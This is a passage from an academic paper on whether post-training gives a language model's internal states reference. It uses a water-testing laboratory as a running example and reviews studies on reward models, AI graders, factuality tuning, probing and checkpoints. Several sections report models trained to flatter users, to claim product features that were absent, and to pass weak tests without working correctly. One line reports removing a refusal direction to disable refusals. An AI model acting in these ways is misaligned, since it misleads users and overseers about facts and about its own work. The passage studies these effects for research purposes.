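Here $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $r$ is the reward, $k$ is how hard training pushes toward high rewards, and $Z_k$ is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Shapira and colleagues write $\beta$ for $k$, but in the DPO formula a larger $\beta$ holds the model back.)

Suppose the model starts out agreeing with the homeowner 40% of the time and correcting the mistake 60% of the time. Agreement earns a higher reward, which makes $e^{kr}$ twice as large for agreement as for correction. After training, the model agrees with probability $0.8/(0.8+0.6)$, or about 57%. If it had started out agreeing only 1% of the time, the same reward would have raised this to about 2%. The reward therefore changes a model very little if it almost always corrected the mistake before training.

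The reward gap depends on how strong the graders' preferences are, as well as how many favor each side. For example, graders might compare ten agreeing answers with the same correction. They might prefer nine of them to the correction 55% of the time, but the tenth, a much worse answer, only 5% of the time. A standard reward model works with log-odds, which are about +0.2 for each of the nine and −2.9 for the tenth. The total is negative, so the average reward for agreement is lower than the reward for correction, even though most graders preferred agreement in nine of the ten comparisons. An auditor who only counts the cases where graders preferred a false answer to a true one could therefore misjudge whether training favored agreement or correction.

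Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and scored 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches made agreement more common on those prompts and correction more common on the rest. Since every prompt contained a false belief, the figure doesn't apply to ordinary questions. Still, each prompt states the user's opinion, so a model can easily learn to predict when agreement will be rewarded. In some conversations, such rewards could favor a state that tracks lead, and in others, one that tracks what the homeowner hopes.

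### AI graders

Developers can also have another model do the grading. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants this way. The assistant could see the features of three products, and customers had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, chose what to buy and marked which of two conversations it preferred. As training went on, the simulated customers became more satisfied but made worse purchases. One trained assistant told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the three sets had 8K resolution, when none did.

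In a second paper, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how such training changed the assistant's claims. They ran 3,600 scenarios in which the assistant's information showed that a product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it didn't, or left the matter open. When the product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed it was there 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the information left the matter open, that rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The association between the facts and the assistant's claims, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

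Both papers call the training RLHF, but the feedback came from Llama-3.1-70B, so they are direct evidence about AI graders and only indirect evidence about people. They are also a problem for the view that post-training in general ties a model's answers to the world, because here it weakened an existing tie. The assistant's estimates of the facts, elicited through multiple-choice questions, changed less than its claims did. Liang and colleagues conclude that the assistant had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. Feedback could similarly leave a model's lead-tracking state intact while making its reports less dependent on that state.

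In a second version of the *RLHS* experiments, the simulated customer learned how the purchase would turn out before giving feedback, for instance whether the television really had 8K resolution. Assistants trained on this hindsight feedback got better at getting customers what they needed. Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people. Right after the conversation, the average rating was 3.74 out of 5 for the ordinary version and 3.69 for the hindsight version. Once buyers found out whether the product met their requirements, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71, and 64% of those who had used the ordinary version regretted their decision, compared with 23% for the hindsight version. An audit that relied on the immediate ratings would have missed almost all of this difference.

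### Factuality tuning

Tian and colleagues' experiment comes close to Coelho Mollo and Millière's simple case, in which judges consider only truth. They had a model write ten short biographies of each of several hundred well-known people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into claims, and a smaller model checked them against the person's Wikipedia article. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to favor the biography in each pair with the larger share of supported claims. They did the same for questions about common illnesses.

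On people who weren't in the training data, the method cut Llama-2's errors per biography from 5.19 to 2.00 and raised its correct statements from 12.19 to 17.06. Those scores came from the same automatic checker, so Tian and colleagues also asked people to check biographies by an older model, Llama-1. These checkers found that the share of correct statements rose from 58% to 85%. However, like the program, they worked from the Wikipedia articles. Strictly, then, the feedback selected for agreement with Wikipedia. For famous people and common illnesses this is nearly the same as selecting for truth, but where an article is wrong, the program, the human checkers and the tuned model could all make the same mistake.

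A second version used no outside source. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama-1 answered the question 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. This also cut Llama-2's errors, to 2.06 per biography, though the number of correct statements fell slightly. The method works because models tend to be right more often when they answer consistently. But the outside world affected which biography was preferred only through what a model had already learned in pre-training. If Llama-1 had wrongly learned that a certain peak always means lead, it would have given the same wrong answer all 20 times, and the claim would have received the highest possible score. So an auditor can't infer from a gain in accuracy that the graders checked claims against an outside source.

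*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) uses DPO to make summaries factually consistent. In work on summaries, "factually consistent" usually means that the summary agrees with the document, whether or not the document is true, so a faithful summary of a mistaken laboratory report would do well.

Developers also rarely tune for truth alone. *FLAME* (2024) reports that tuning only for factuality can make a model worse at following instructions, and that tuning for instruction-following can make it less factual, because that feedback encourages long, detailed answers. When developers combine the two, an answer with a false detail can still rank higher because it is thorough, so the auditor also needs to know how much each standard counted.

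### Verifiable rewards

Checking answers with a program removes some of the usual reasons for approving a false one, such as a rater's hurt feelings or impatience. How the program's approval relates to the world depends on the check. Unit tests make the reward depend on what the code does when it runs, so there is a fairly good case that training on code selects states because they carry information about what programs do. This gives no reason to think the same training selects states because they carry information about metals. Bhaskar and colleagues found that models trained on mathematics with verifiable rewards did worse on a general chat benchmark than standard instruction-tuned models, so even ordinary skills may not carry over.

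A model can also pass a check without doing the task. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, each problem came with 34 tests on average, but the reward covered only the two easiest. The researchers chose these two because human judges, working on their own, wrote only two or three simple tests per program. After RLHF, the programs were correct no more often, but they passed the judges' own tests. One program passed all four of a judge's tests, and the judge was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set. When the reward required passing every test, correctness improved. Chandna and colleagues add that the setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read.

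Shapira and colleagues regard a bias in a verifiable reward as a specification failure, meaning that someone wrote the wrong check, whereas a bias in a preference reward reflects what the graders preferred. An auditor therefore needs to know about the evidence and habits of human graders, but can read a program's check and try to think of wrong answers that would pass.

Even a check that never passes a wrong answer can train a model to guess. Suppose the readings are ambiguous and the model's best estimate is a 30% chance of lead, 25% of cadmium and smaller chances of other metals. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, "lead" scores 0.3 on average and "I can't tell from these readings" scores 0. Adam Kalai and colleagues made this argument in 2025 about the benchmarks developers use to compare models. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, guessing raises the average score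 only when the chance of being right is above one half. Both scoring rules favor a state that tracks lead, but only the second favors abstaining when the model's best answer is probably wrong. For an overseer reading "the sample contains lead", whether the model was trained to abstain in such cases could matter more than what the state is about.

### Feedback from live users

Most of the feedback that users give a chatbot doesn't train it. The company may only store a thumbs-up in a database, or use it to help decide which version to release. A stored memory, such as "my house has lead pipes", is text that software adds to later prompts. When a user corrects the model mid-conversation, the correction becomes part of the text the model reads next. All of these can improve the model's answers without changing its weights. The argument from post-training requires a state that is still there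 because it worked, and these kinds of feedback don't produce one unless the developer later trains on them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière might draw the line somewhat differently. They no longer treat in-context learning as a separate route to grounding, but they still use it in their argument from pre-training. They suggest that when a prompt contains worked examples of a task about the world, such as matching color words to numerical color values, the network may carry out a kind of optimization as it reads, and so select patterns of activity that suit the task. This stretches the idea of selection a long way, since the pattern is gone when the conversation ends. The general ability to learn from examples lasts, but it came from pre-training, which did change the weights.

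Developers sometimes train models on user feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had become excessively flattering. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Chandna and colleagues are skeptical of the laboratory evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead. They accept that optimizing for user feedback has had this effect in real products, but they consider user feedback importantly different from feedback by paid annotators.

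One possible reason for the difference is that the user who holds the mistaken belief also grades the answer, as when a homeowner who is sure there's no lead in the water grades a report that says there is. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback favors agreement most strongly when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, though they haven't tested this.

The code editor Cursor trains its autocomplete feature on whether programmers accept its suggestions. In a 2025 post, the company gave example rewards of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$, so the model does best by making no suggestion when $p$ is below 25%. This discourages suggestions that programmers are unlikely to accept, but the model still learns to predict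 acceptance, and a programmer can accept a line without noticing a bug in it until later.

Users have one advantage over annotators in that they are often dealing with the thing itself. Pepp has suggested that models may have contact with objects through their users. A technician who holds the bottle and types in its readings provides such contact, because a causal path runs from this water, through the technician, to the model's answer. That could help explain how "the sample" comes to refer to this bottle and not another, which the history of the word can't explain. This contact doesn't depend on anyone grading the answer, so it doesn't give the model's internal state a function. If the report is wrong and the technician throws the bottle away, the network doesn't change. The contact matters for selection only if the technician finds out what was in the water and the developer trains on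 that result.

### What public records leave out

Developers usually name the methods they used to train a model, such as instruction tuning and RLHF, and may describe the graders in general terms. They are much less likely to disclose how long the graders had, what they could look up, how often they were wrong, how many of the comparisons concerned chemistry or how much weight accuracy had relative to helpfulness. Even a fairly open record can have gaps. Wen and colleagues published their code and listed the reward models' inputs in an appendix. The list doesn't include the story, but they never point out its absence in the paper, and another team had to work on the code to establish that it was missing. OpenAI explained the part user ratings played in the GPT-4o update only after the update had gone wrong.

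These gaps make it easier to undermine a claim about a model than to establish one. If a record shows that the graders never saw the readings, the feedback had almost no chance to select a state for tracking lead, whatever the developer intended. If it shows that experts rated the answers for accuracy, the feedback probably favored truth in some subjects, but water analysis may not have been one of them. In most cases the record will leave open whether "lead" refers, which doesn't mean that the word fails to refer. If the word inherits its reference from human text, it has that reference however badly the grading went. On versions of the theory that count only recent selection, the last stages of training matter most, but a published account may not cover them, because the company may keep adjusting the model afterward.

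The table applies the four questions to each kind of feedback and adds what the feedback tends to favor.

| Feedback | Who or what grades | Grader's evidence | Where truth and approval come apart | Changes weights? | What it tends to favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Nobody; a person or another model writes the answer | Whatever the writer had | Mistakes in the written answers | Yes | Answers like the written ones |
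| Human preferences | People, often through a reward model | Sometimes only the request and the answers | False answers that look right or agree with the user | Yes | Truth where graders can recognize it, otherwise what persuades or pleases them |
| AI graders | Another model | Whatever the developer shows it | Claims that please until the outcome is clear | Yes | Immediate approval, or good outcomes if the grader sees them |
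| Factuality tuning | A fact-checking program or a model's own consistency | A reference text, or nothing new | Errors in the reference text; consistent mistakes | Yes | Agreement with the reference text or with a model's usual answer |
| Verifiable rewards | A program | Tests or a stored answer | Outputs that pass without doing the task; lucky guesses | Yes | Passing the check |
| User signals that developers train on | Users | Their own experience, often before they know the outcome | Flattery; errors that users don't notice | Yes | Answers that users like or accept |
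| Stored memory and corrections in conversation | Users | Their own experience | Users' own mistakes | No | Nothing lasting in the network |

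## Testing a model for reference gained in post-training

Suppose an auditor has the laboratory's finished model and can run it on any input, measure anything inside it and change any of its parameters. This access isn't enough to establish that post-training gave the model's states reference if reference depends on history, as some theories hold. Swamp LLM and the lucky model each have the same parameters as a model with a different history, so tests of the parameters alone can't distinguish either one from its counterpart.

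Tests are still useful because they can provide evidence against a claim about what training selected. If recent tuning kept a state because it carried information about lead, the state should normally still carry that information, and the model should use it. If an auditor finds neither, that is evidence against the claim. If the auditor finds both, they still need the training record or another training run to learn how the state came to be there.

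Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, build this distinction into their audit. To pass one of its clauses, a mechanism must contribute to the system's success now, and training must have retained it because of that contribution. The auditor tests the first part by disabling the mechanism, and marks the second as certified, failed or uncertified. Quigley and Maynard tried this on a small program that moves around a plane in response to commands like "red west", meaning the point one step west of the red landmark. The program got seven of eight commands right, but none after they disabled the mechanism that uses the direction word. They still marked the second part as uncertified, because disabling a mechanism shows only what it does now.

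Either of the two parts can be true without the other. A by-product of training may be useful even though training didn't retain it for that use. Training may also have retained a mechanism for a certain effect, but switching it off changes nothing because another mechanism takes over. So if an auditor disables a lead-tracking state and the answers stay the same, that doesn't show that the state has no such function.

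### What to look for

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activity in a network represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. Harding applies the criteria to linguistic properties, such as whether a noun is the subject of its sentence, but they also make sense for lead. To support the claim about post-training, an auditor must also show that post-training created the pattern, strengthened it or gave it a new use.

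The first criterion is easy to meet in the laboratory's case because the instrument readings are in the prompt, so any network that retains its input carries some information about lead. The second criterion excludes information that has no effect on the answer.

The third criterion is more controversial. One reason to include it is that representation should explain why a system succeeds, and misrepresentation should explain why it fails. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that neither explains anything by itself, so criteria for detecting representations can leave misrepresentation out. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also treats the criterion as redundant for its purposes.

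Questions about reference, though, are hard to answer without the criterion. In the invented example of 1,000 comparisons, the peak-tracking state meets the first two criteria for lead as well as for the peak. The two interpretations differ only on whether the state is mistaken when only one of the two is present. An auditor can discover that the state follows the peak in such cases, but needs the training record and a theory of content to decide whether that is a mistake.

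### Probes, interventions and checkpoints

In *probing*, researchers run a model on many inputs, record its internal activity and train a separate classifier to predict some property from that activity. To probe for lead, they would train the classifier on samples whose contents they know and test it on new ones. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that probes make sense as evidence if representing something partly means carrying information about it. But a probe can succeed without revealing much about the network. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used probes on language models to predict whether German texts came from people or from AI. The probes did well, but classifiers that only counted words did about as well or better. A probe for lead would similarly be more convincing if it beat a simple formula applied to the readings.

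*Interventions* test whether the model uses information in its network's activity. Researchers change the activity while the network is running and see whether the answer changes. One method, activation patching, copies in activity from a run on another sample. Another, steering, takes the average difference in activity between contaminated and clean samples and adds it to the activity for a clean one. If the model then reports lead, and random changes of the same size don't have this effect, it probably uses the information.

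A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model's parameters saved at some point in training. Some developers publish one for each stage, so researchers can run the same tests on all of them, or move activity and even whole layers from one to another. A fair comparison needs a prompt format that the earlier model can handle. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tested whether models abandon correct answers when the prompt contains a misleading hint such as "I think the answer is B". With prompts in chat format, post-training seemed to make four of six models more likely to do so. But most of the base models could barely answer questions in chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, which both versions could handle, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four.

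### Truth before and after post-training

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. To find where the models use factual knowledge, they took pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied activity from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, one place at a time, and measured how far the answer moved toward "TRUE". The places that mattered were almost the same before and after post-training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher for Llama on all seven sets of statements. Activity copied from the base model into the post-trained model nearly always moved the answer too. Copying from the post-trained model into the base model often failed, which suggests that post-training also created some new representations.

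Du and colleagues also looked for a *truth direction*, the average difference in activity between true and false statements. They used the base model's direction to classify statements from the activity of the final Llama model. On every test set, its accuracy was within four percentage points of that of the final model's own direction. For statements about the symbols of chemical elements, the base model's direction was 95.1% accurate and the final model's was 96.2% accurate. Steering the final model with the base model's direction changed its answers about as much as steering it with its own.

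This similarity might only show that the method is bad at detecting change, but the same study found a large change in the model's "refusal direction". Removing the final model's version cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's version left them at 95%.

It is less clear that the truth direction represents truth. Laubrock used statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true even though the city and country don't match. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained on simple statements without "not" ranked false negated statements above true ones. It had apparently learned to detect whether the city and country matched, which is the same as truth only in statements without "not". Du and colleagues' truth tests didn't include a separate set of negated statements, so their direction might have had the same limitation.

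Laubrock's models nevertheless had the information they needed. Probes trained on the negated statements themselves separated true from false almost perfectly, both before and after post-training. The question was whether the models' answers would use this information. The table shows how well the probes or answers separate true statements from false ones in four models. Zero is chance, a negative score means that false statements tend to rank above true ones, and 4.54 is the maximum.

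| Model | Probe, base and final | Answers, base | Answers, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54, 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54, 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54, 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54, 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

(Two Gemma models also improved, but their base versions rarely answered "True" or "False", so Laubrock advises caution about them.)

Before post-training, the truth of a negated statement could already be read from OLMo 2 and Apertus, but their answers made poor use of it. Supervised fine-tuning (also called instruction tuning) fixed this. To locate the fix, Laubrock copied activity from the fine-tuned models into the base models. In OLMo 2, activity at the words of the statement carried up to 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had mostly changed how the model represented the statement. In Apertus, the same test transferred at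 most 23%. Most of the improvement there came from activity in the part of the prompt after the statement, where the model prepares its answer, so fine-tuning had mostly changed how the answer used the representation.

### Old states with new uses

Post-training also teaches many models to admit when they don't know something. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how Gemma 2 does this, using existing sparse autoencoders trained on the base model. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active for names the model knew facts about, and others for unfamiliar names such as "Michael Joordan". In the chat version of the smaller model, strengthening the feature for unfamiliar names made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown people, films, songs and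 cities. Removing the feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals.

The feature probably did something useful before post-training, since strengthening it also weakened the processes that retrieve facts about a name. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training repurposed it. This is a good example of an existing state getting a new use, but not of a new link to the world, because the feature indicates something about the model, namely whether it can recall facts about a person. A real but obscure basketball player and an invented one could produce the same activity.

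Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, looked for features that exist only after chat training. A *crosscoder* describes the activity of two models with one shared list of features, but each feature can have a different strength in each model. A feature with zero strength in the base model looks like something that chat training added. Minder and colleagues found that most of the apparently new features in Gemma 2 2B were artifacts of the usual method. The method penalizes strength, so it can reduce a weak feature to zero, and it can also miss a concept that the base model builds from other features.

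With a better method, Minder and colleagues still found features that seemed specific to the chat model. One responded when the user stated something false. This is closer to what the argument from post-training requires, since such a feature could help the laboratory's model correct a homeowner who is wrong about lead. But the published description fits a state about false claims and a state about claims an assistant ought to correct equally well. They also acknowledge that they can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an old one that now responds to different inputs.

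Even when post-training clearly strengthens a model's use of a state, it may not have selected the state for the information it carries. Gupta and colleagues identified a few attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between positions in the text, through which misleading hints affected their models' answers. In three models, resetting eight heads to the activity they had without the hint undid 69–92% of the wrong answers the hints had caused. The base models already had these heads. Fine-tuning one base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with such hints, made it follow hints in chat format about as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples.

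The last training stage of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 then increased the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons, even though its verifiable rewards don't directly reward agreement. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a related pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, where post-training hardly changed how the model retrieves answers but amplified the components that carry the user's stated opinion. An auditor who found these changes in the laboratory's model could therefore be wrong to assume that its graders had rewarded agreement with homeowners.

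### What the comparisons mean for the two arguments

These results give some support to the argument from pre-training. Base models have states that carry information about whether statements are true. In some tests they also use these states, since Du and colleagues could change the base model's answers by steering it with its own truth direction. But a state that tracks which words go together would also help with prediction, so these results don't show that pre-training kept such states because they track the world. The negated statements show that tracking truth and tracking which words go together are different. Still, Qwen3 and OLMo 3 judged those statements perfectly before post-training. Laubrock suggests that their pre-training data already contained material resembling instructions. If so, their pre-training may have included some of what Coelho Mollo and Millière credit to later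 stages.

The same results don't refute the argument from post-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument requires only that tuning keep or strengthen some states because of the information they carry, not that it build new ones. It would be undermined if tuned models had no states that tracked the facts, or had them but never used them in their answers.

OLMo 2 and Apertus provide the best evidence for the argument so far. During supervised fine-tuning, their answers came to depend on the truth of negated statements, and Laubrock found that the training data for this stage contained thousands of requests to judge statements true or false. However, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on preference tuning, though they allow that instruction tuning might be enough. In OLMo 2, the stages after supervised fine-tuning lowered the score slightly, from 3.36 to 3.10. Laubrock also can't show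 which examples caused the improvement, and mentions that mathematical and reasoning tasks might have taught the models to read more carefully. Their training history therefore remains uncertified by Quigley and Maynard's standard.

None of these studies tested whether a model has a state about lead or any other particular substance. A general truth direction might help a model classify the sentence "the sample contains lead" as true or false, but it wouldn't show what the word "lead" is about.

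### A precedent for changing the labels

To find out why a state is there, researchers can repeat the training with different feedback and see whether the state still appears. Quigley and Maynard list this among the controls that could support a historical claim. Laubrock's training study came close to this test. Laubrock fine-tuned several copies of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations. Some copies also received 1,994 judgments about whether news articles came from a person or an AI. Only the labels differed among these copies. One set of labels was correct, another followed a stereotype that formal writing comes from AI, and a third was random.

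Copies trained on correct labels scored 4.28, close to perfect, on new articles of the same kind. Copies trained on the stereotype or random labels scored near zero. Probes at the articles' words gave nearly the same results in all the copies, so the labels had mostly changed how the models used information they already had.

But the copies trained on correct labels did worse than chance on short chat messages, scoring −0.58. They relied on features that distinguish AI from human news articles, and in chats those features tend to indicate the wrong answer. Every training label was true, so accurate feedback can teach a model to rely on a sign that happens to be reliable in the training data, and the mistake appears only in cases where the sign is wrong. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the training data included cases that would have penalized the obvious shortcuts, as well as whether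 the labels were true.

The stereotype labels in Laubrock's study came from a formula, so the study didn't include feedback from people approving the answers they found convincing. The models also learned by imitating answers, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns preferences between answers.

### A proposed experiment with three sets of labels

An experiment on the water samples could fill both gaps. The following design is a proposal, and its numbers are invented. The laboratory starts with one base model, teaches it the format of the answers, and makes three copies. It collects instrument readings from 2,000 samples and pairs each set of readings with the same two answers, "The sample contains lead" and "The sample contains no lead". It then tunes each copy by DPO on the same 2,000 pairs, with a different source of labels:

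- For the *fact-tuned* copy, a reliable assay determines the preferred answer.
- For the *approval-tuned* copy, people who see only the printout choose the answer they find more convincing.
- For the *shuffled* copy, the laboratory takes the assay's labels and reassigns them to samples at random. "Contains lead" wins as often as it does for the fact-tuned copy, but which samples it wins for has nothing to do with the water.

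Suppose the peak is misleading in 400 of the 2,000 samples, and people choose the false answer for 320 of those but the true answer for all of the other 1,600. The fact labels and the approval labels then agree on 84% of the samples. As in the example of 1,000 comparisons, the fact labels still favor a state that tracks lead, while the approval labels favor one that tracks the peak.

The laboratory would test the copies on 400 new divergence cases, in which the answer that people approve is false. Half would be clean samples that show the peak, and half would be contaminated samples in which something hides the peak. A model that always reports lead would get 200 right, one that tracks lead perfectly would get all 400 right, and one that tracks only the peak would get none right. The laboratory should first check that the readings contain enough detail for a chemist or an ordinary statistical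 program to tell which samples contain lead.

Scores on this test would show which sign the answers follow. To find out how the model produces them, the laboratory would also train probes for lead and for the peak, using samples that have one without the other, and then intervene on each state in all three copies and in the starting model. This matters most for the approval-tuned copy, which might give the same false reports whether it has no usable state about lead or has one and fails to use it in its answers. Researchers could also use a crosscoder to look for unexpected changes. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) describes one that compares a base model with two differently tuned versions at once.

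The table shows what the main views imply about the results.

| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Argument from post-training | A lead-tracking state affects the fact-tuned copy's answers more than it affects those of the starting model or shuffled copy | The starting model or shuffled copy uses such a state just as much |
| Argument from pre-training | The base model already has a lead-tracking state and uses it to predict chemists' conclusions | Probes find no such state, or changing it leaves those predictions the same |
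| Neander's and Shea's theories | The fact-tuned copy's state is about lead and the approval-tuned copy's is about the peak | The two copies rely on the same state to the same extent |
| Inherited reference | "Lead" refers to lead in every copy, whatever the copy answers | No result of this experiment |
| Interpretation by present behavior | Copies that behave alike mean the same thing, however the laboratory tuned them | No result of this experiment |

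If the fact-tuned and approval-tuned copies relied on the same state, this would undermine the difference in content predicted in the entry about Neander and Shea, but it wouldn't refute their theories. On both theories, what a state is about depends on what training selected, and the labels might have failed to select different states. On Millikan's theory, as applied earlier, both copies' states might be about the answer that wins, and no score could rule this out.

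The experiment can't refute the view that reference is inherited, because that view concerns the word's history, which all the copies share. Someone who follows Evans might think that "lead" would eventually come to refer to the peak in the approval-tuned copy, but 2,000 comparisons are few next to all the human uses in the training text. Butlin's view creates a problem for the experimenters, because if they deliberately train one copy to imitate mistaken graders, they don't intend it to detect lead. On that view, its function therefore differs from that of a model whose makers made the same mistakes in good faith.

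The two arguments can both be right, since the starting model might already use a lead-tracking state and fact labels might make its answers depend more on that state. The argument from post-training would lose support if the fact-tuned copy did well only because it kept doing what the starting model did.

The laboratory could add a harder test using a rare lead compound that the assay misses but a more expensive method detects. If the compound is detectable from the readings and the fact-tuned copy still reports clean water, its answers may follow the assay's results rather than the presence of lead. The training set would need to include some samples of the compound with the assay's false labels. Otherwise, the copy might fail only because it had never seen anything similar.

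### What could distort the results

Using the same two sentences for every sample keeps graders from preferring an answer because it is longer or more polite, but it also makes the task unlike ordinary preference tuning. A second version could let the wording vary, as long as the laboratory checked that the true answers weren't also more polished.

A tuned copy might also become more willing to report lead without getting better at detecting it. The balanced test set guards against mistaking one change for the other, and the laboratory should record how strongly each copy favors each answer as well as the answer it gives. In Laubrock's study, copies that had practiced an unrelated task never answered "AI" to any question about authorship, but how strongly they favored each answer still showed which texts they rated more likely to be AI-written.

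The approval labels are less consistent than the assay labels, because people choose the true answer in some misleading cases and the false one in others. If the approval-tuned copy did badly, this inconsistency might be the reason. To check, the laboratory could tune a fourth copy on assay labels with 320 reversed at random. This copy would have as many false labels as the approval-tuned copy, but they wouldn't favor the peak. If the fourth copy still tracked lead, inconsistency alone wouldn't explain the approval-tuned copy's mistakes.

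Prior knowledge is harder to deal with. The base model may have read thousands of reports from the same kind of instrument, and a few comparisons might be enough to bring out what it learned. Testing the base model first would reveal some of this knowledge. The laboratory could also repeat the experiment with readings from an instrument that no published text describes. A state that connected those readings with lead would then have to come largely from the tuning, although the model would still have learned the word "lead" in pretraining.

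Probes can mislead if the prompts differ. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that asking a model to judge whether a statement is correct can change a truth probe's direction. For simple factual statements, the directions with and without the instruction were almost unrelated. The laboratory should therefore use identical prompts for all the copies and repeat the tests with several wordings. It should also train several copies on each set of labels, because Laubrock's copies trained on random labels varied widely in which answer they favored.

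Even a clear result would apply directly only to these copies. Most overseers use a commercial model whose base version and training data they can't obtain, so they would have to run the experiment on an open model. They could apply the result to the commercial model only to the extent that its developers had given it similar feedback on similar questions.

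## Does reference make a model's reports easier to check?

Most overseers can't repeat a model's training with different labels, so they may never find out whether post-training gave its internal states reference. Even if they did, they would still have to check whether the model's reports are true. In the same way, a proof that the word "lead" in the laboratory's report refers to the metal wouldn't show whether the report is right about the bottle of water.

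### Why reference seems to matter

A report can be wrong only if there is some condition under which it would be right. If the report were like the ants' trail in the sand, it would have no such condition, so the overseer could learn about the water from an assay that found no lead, but the assay wouldn't show that the report was false. The correctness condition also determines which check is relevant. Someone who thinks "lead" refers to the metal will test the water, while someone who thinks it refers to the peak on the printout will reread the printout and find nothing wrong.

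Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, develop this argument with a story about a mortgage. A bank turns down Lucie's application because a program called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. Lucie wants to know what "550" means and what makes it mean that, and the bank shows her the network's calculations, which don't help. Cappelen and Dever's answer resembles the argument from post-training. They say the score is about credit risk because programmers trained the network on cases that people had labeled as high or low risk. They think that if we can't work out what such programs' outputs mean, we will find it much harder to tell when and why the programs make mistakes.

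Their best example is a program that predicts which borrowers will default. Its programmers later change the feedback to reflect how much money each mistake costs the bank. The program may now misjudge more defaults and still save the bank money. Suppose it approves ten small loans, and all ten borrowers default at little cost. It has made ten mistakes if its "yes" still means "this borrower won't default", but none if its "yes" now means "this loan won't lead to a costly default". The programmers then use the bank's overall finances as feedback. Profits rise, but nobody can tell which features of an application the program responds to.

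Cappelen and Dever reject the idea that a loan model's "yes" means "this loan will improve the bank's finances". They compare the model to a human adviser who, when the bank asks how he chooses loans, says he picks the ones that will improve its finances. He would be repeating the goal the bank set him, not describing what he looks for. On their view, then, a change in feedback can change what a verdict means without the people who rely on it knowing the new meaning.

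Public usage gives an overseer some help in working out what the word "lead" refers to, but no help in working out what a pattern of activity inside a network is about. If researchers call a pattern the "lead state", the label is their own, and people have never used the pattern itself to talk about anything. Anyone who wants to say that the state is mistaken first needs some idea of what it is about.

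A second model can describe the pattern in English, but a fluent description of the "lead state" might tell an overseer what the second model knows about water. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods of this kind on questions such as which currency a country uses. With a Llama 3.1 model, the better method got 64% of the answers right on average, and the same model also got 64% when it saw only the original text and none of the internal activity. With a Ministral model, the better method scored 61%, and reading the text alone scored 68%. When the describing model knew facts that the other model didn't, its descriptions often contained its own knowledge.

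Terms that a model coins, like "Residue Q", raise the same problem. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a system that searches for the cause of falling lifespans in a town. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. These may share a feature that no human language has a word for. People could introduce a word, say "gloobish", that means "has whatever feature the system picks out when its red light flashes". Cappelen and Dever call this *semantic deference*, and they think it adds too little, because it lets people say only what they could already say. In *metasemantic deference*, the word would mean the feature itself, and the system's use would only help to fix which feature that is. It is much less clear how people could achieve this.

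An overseer who defines Residue Q as "whatever the model calls Residue Q" can never catch the model misapplying the term. To catch such mistakes, the overseer needs a standard for correct use other than the model's own verdicts.

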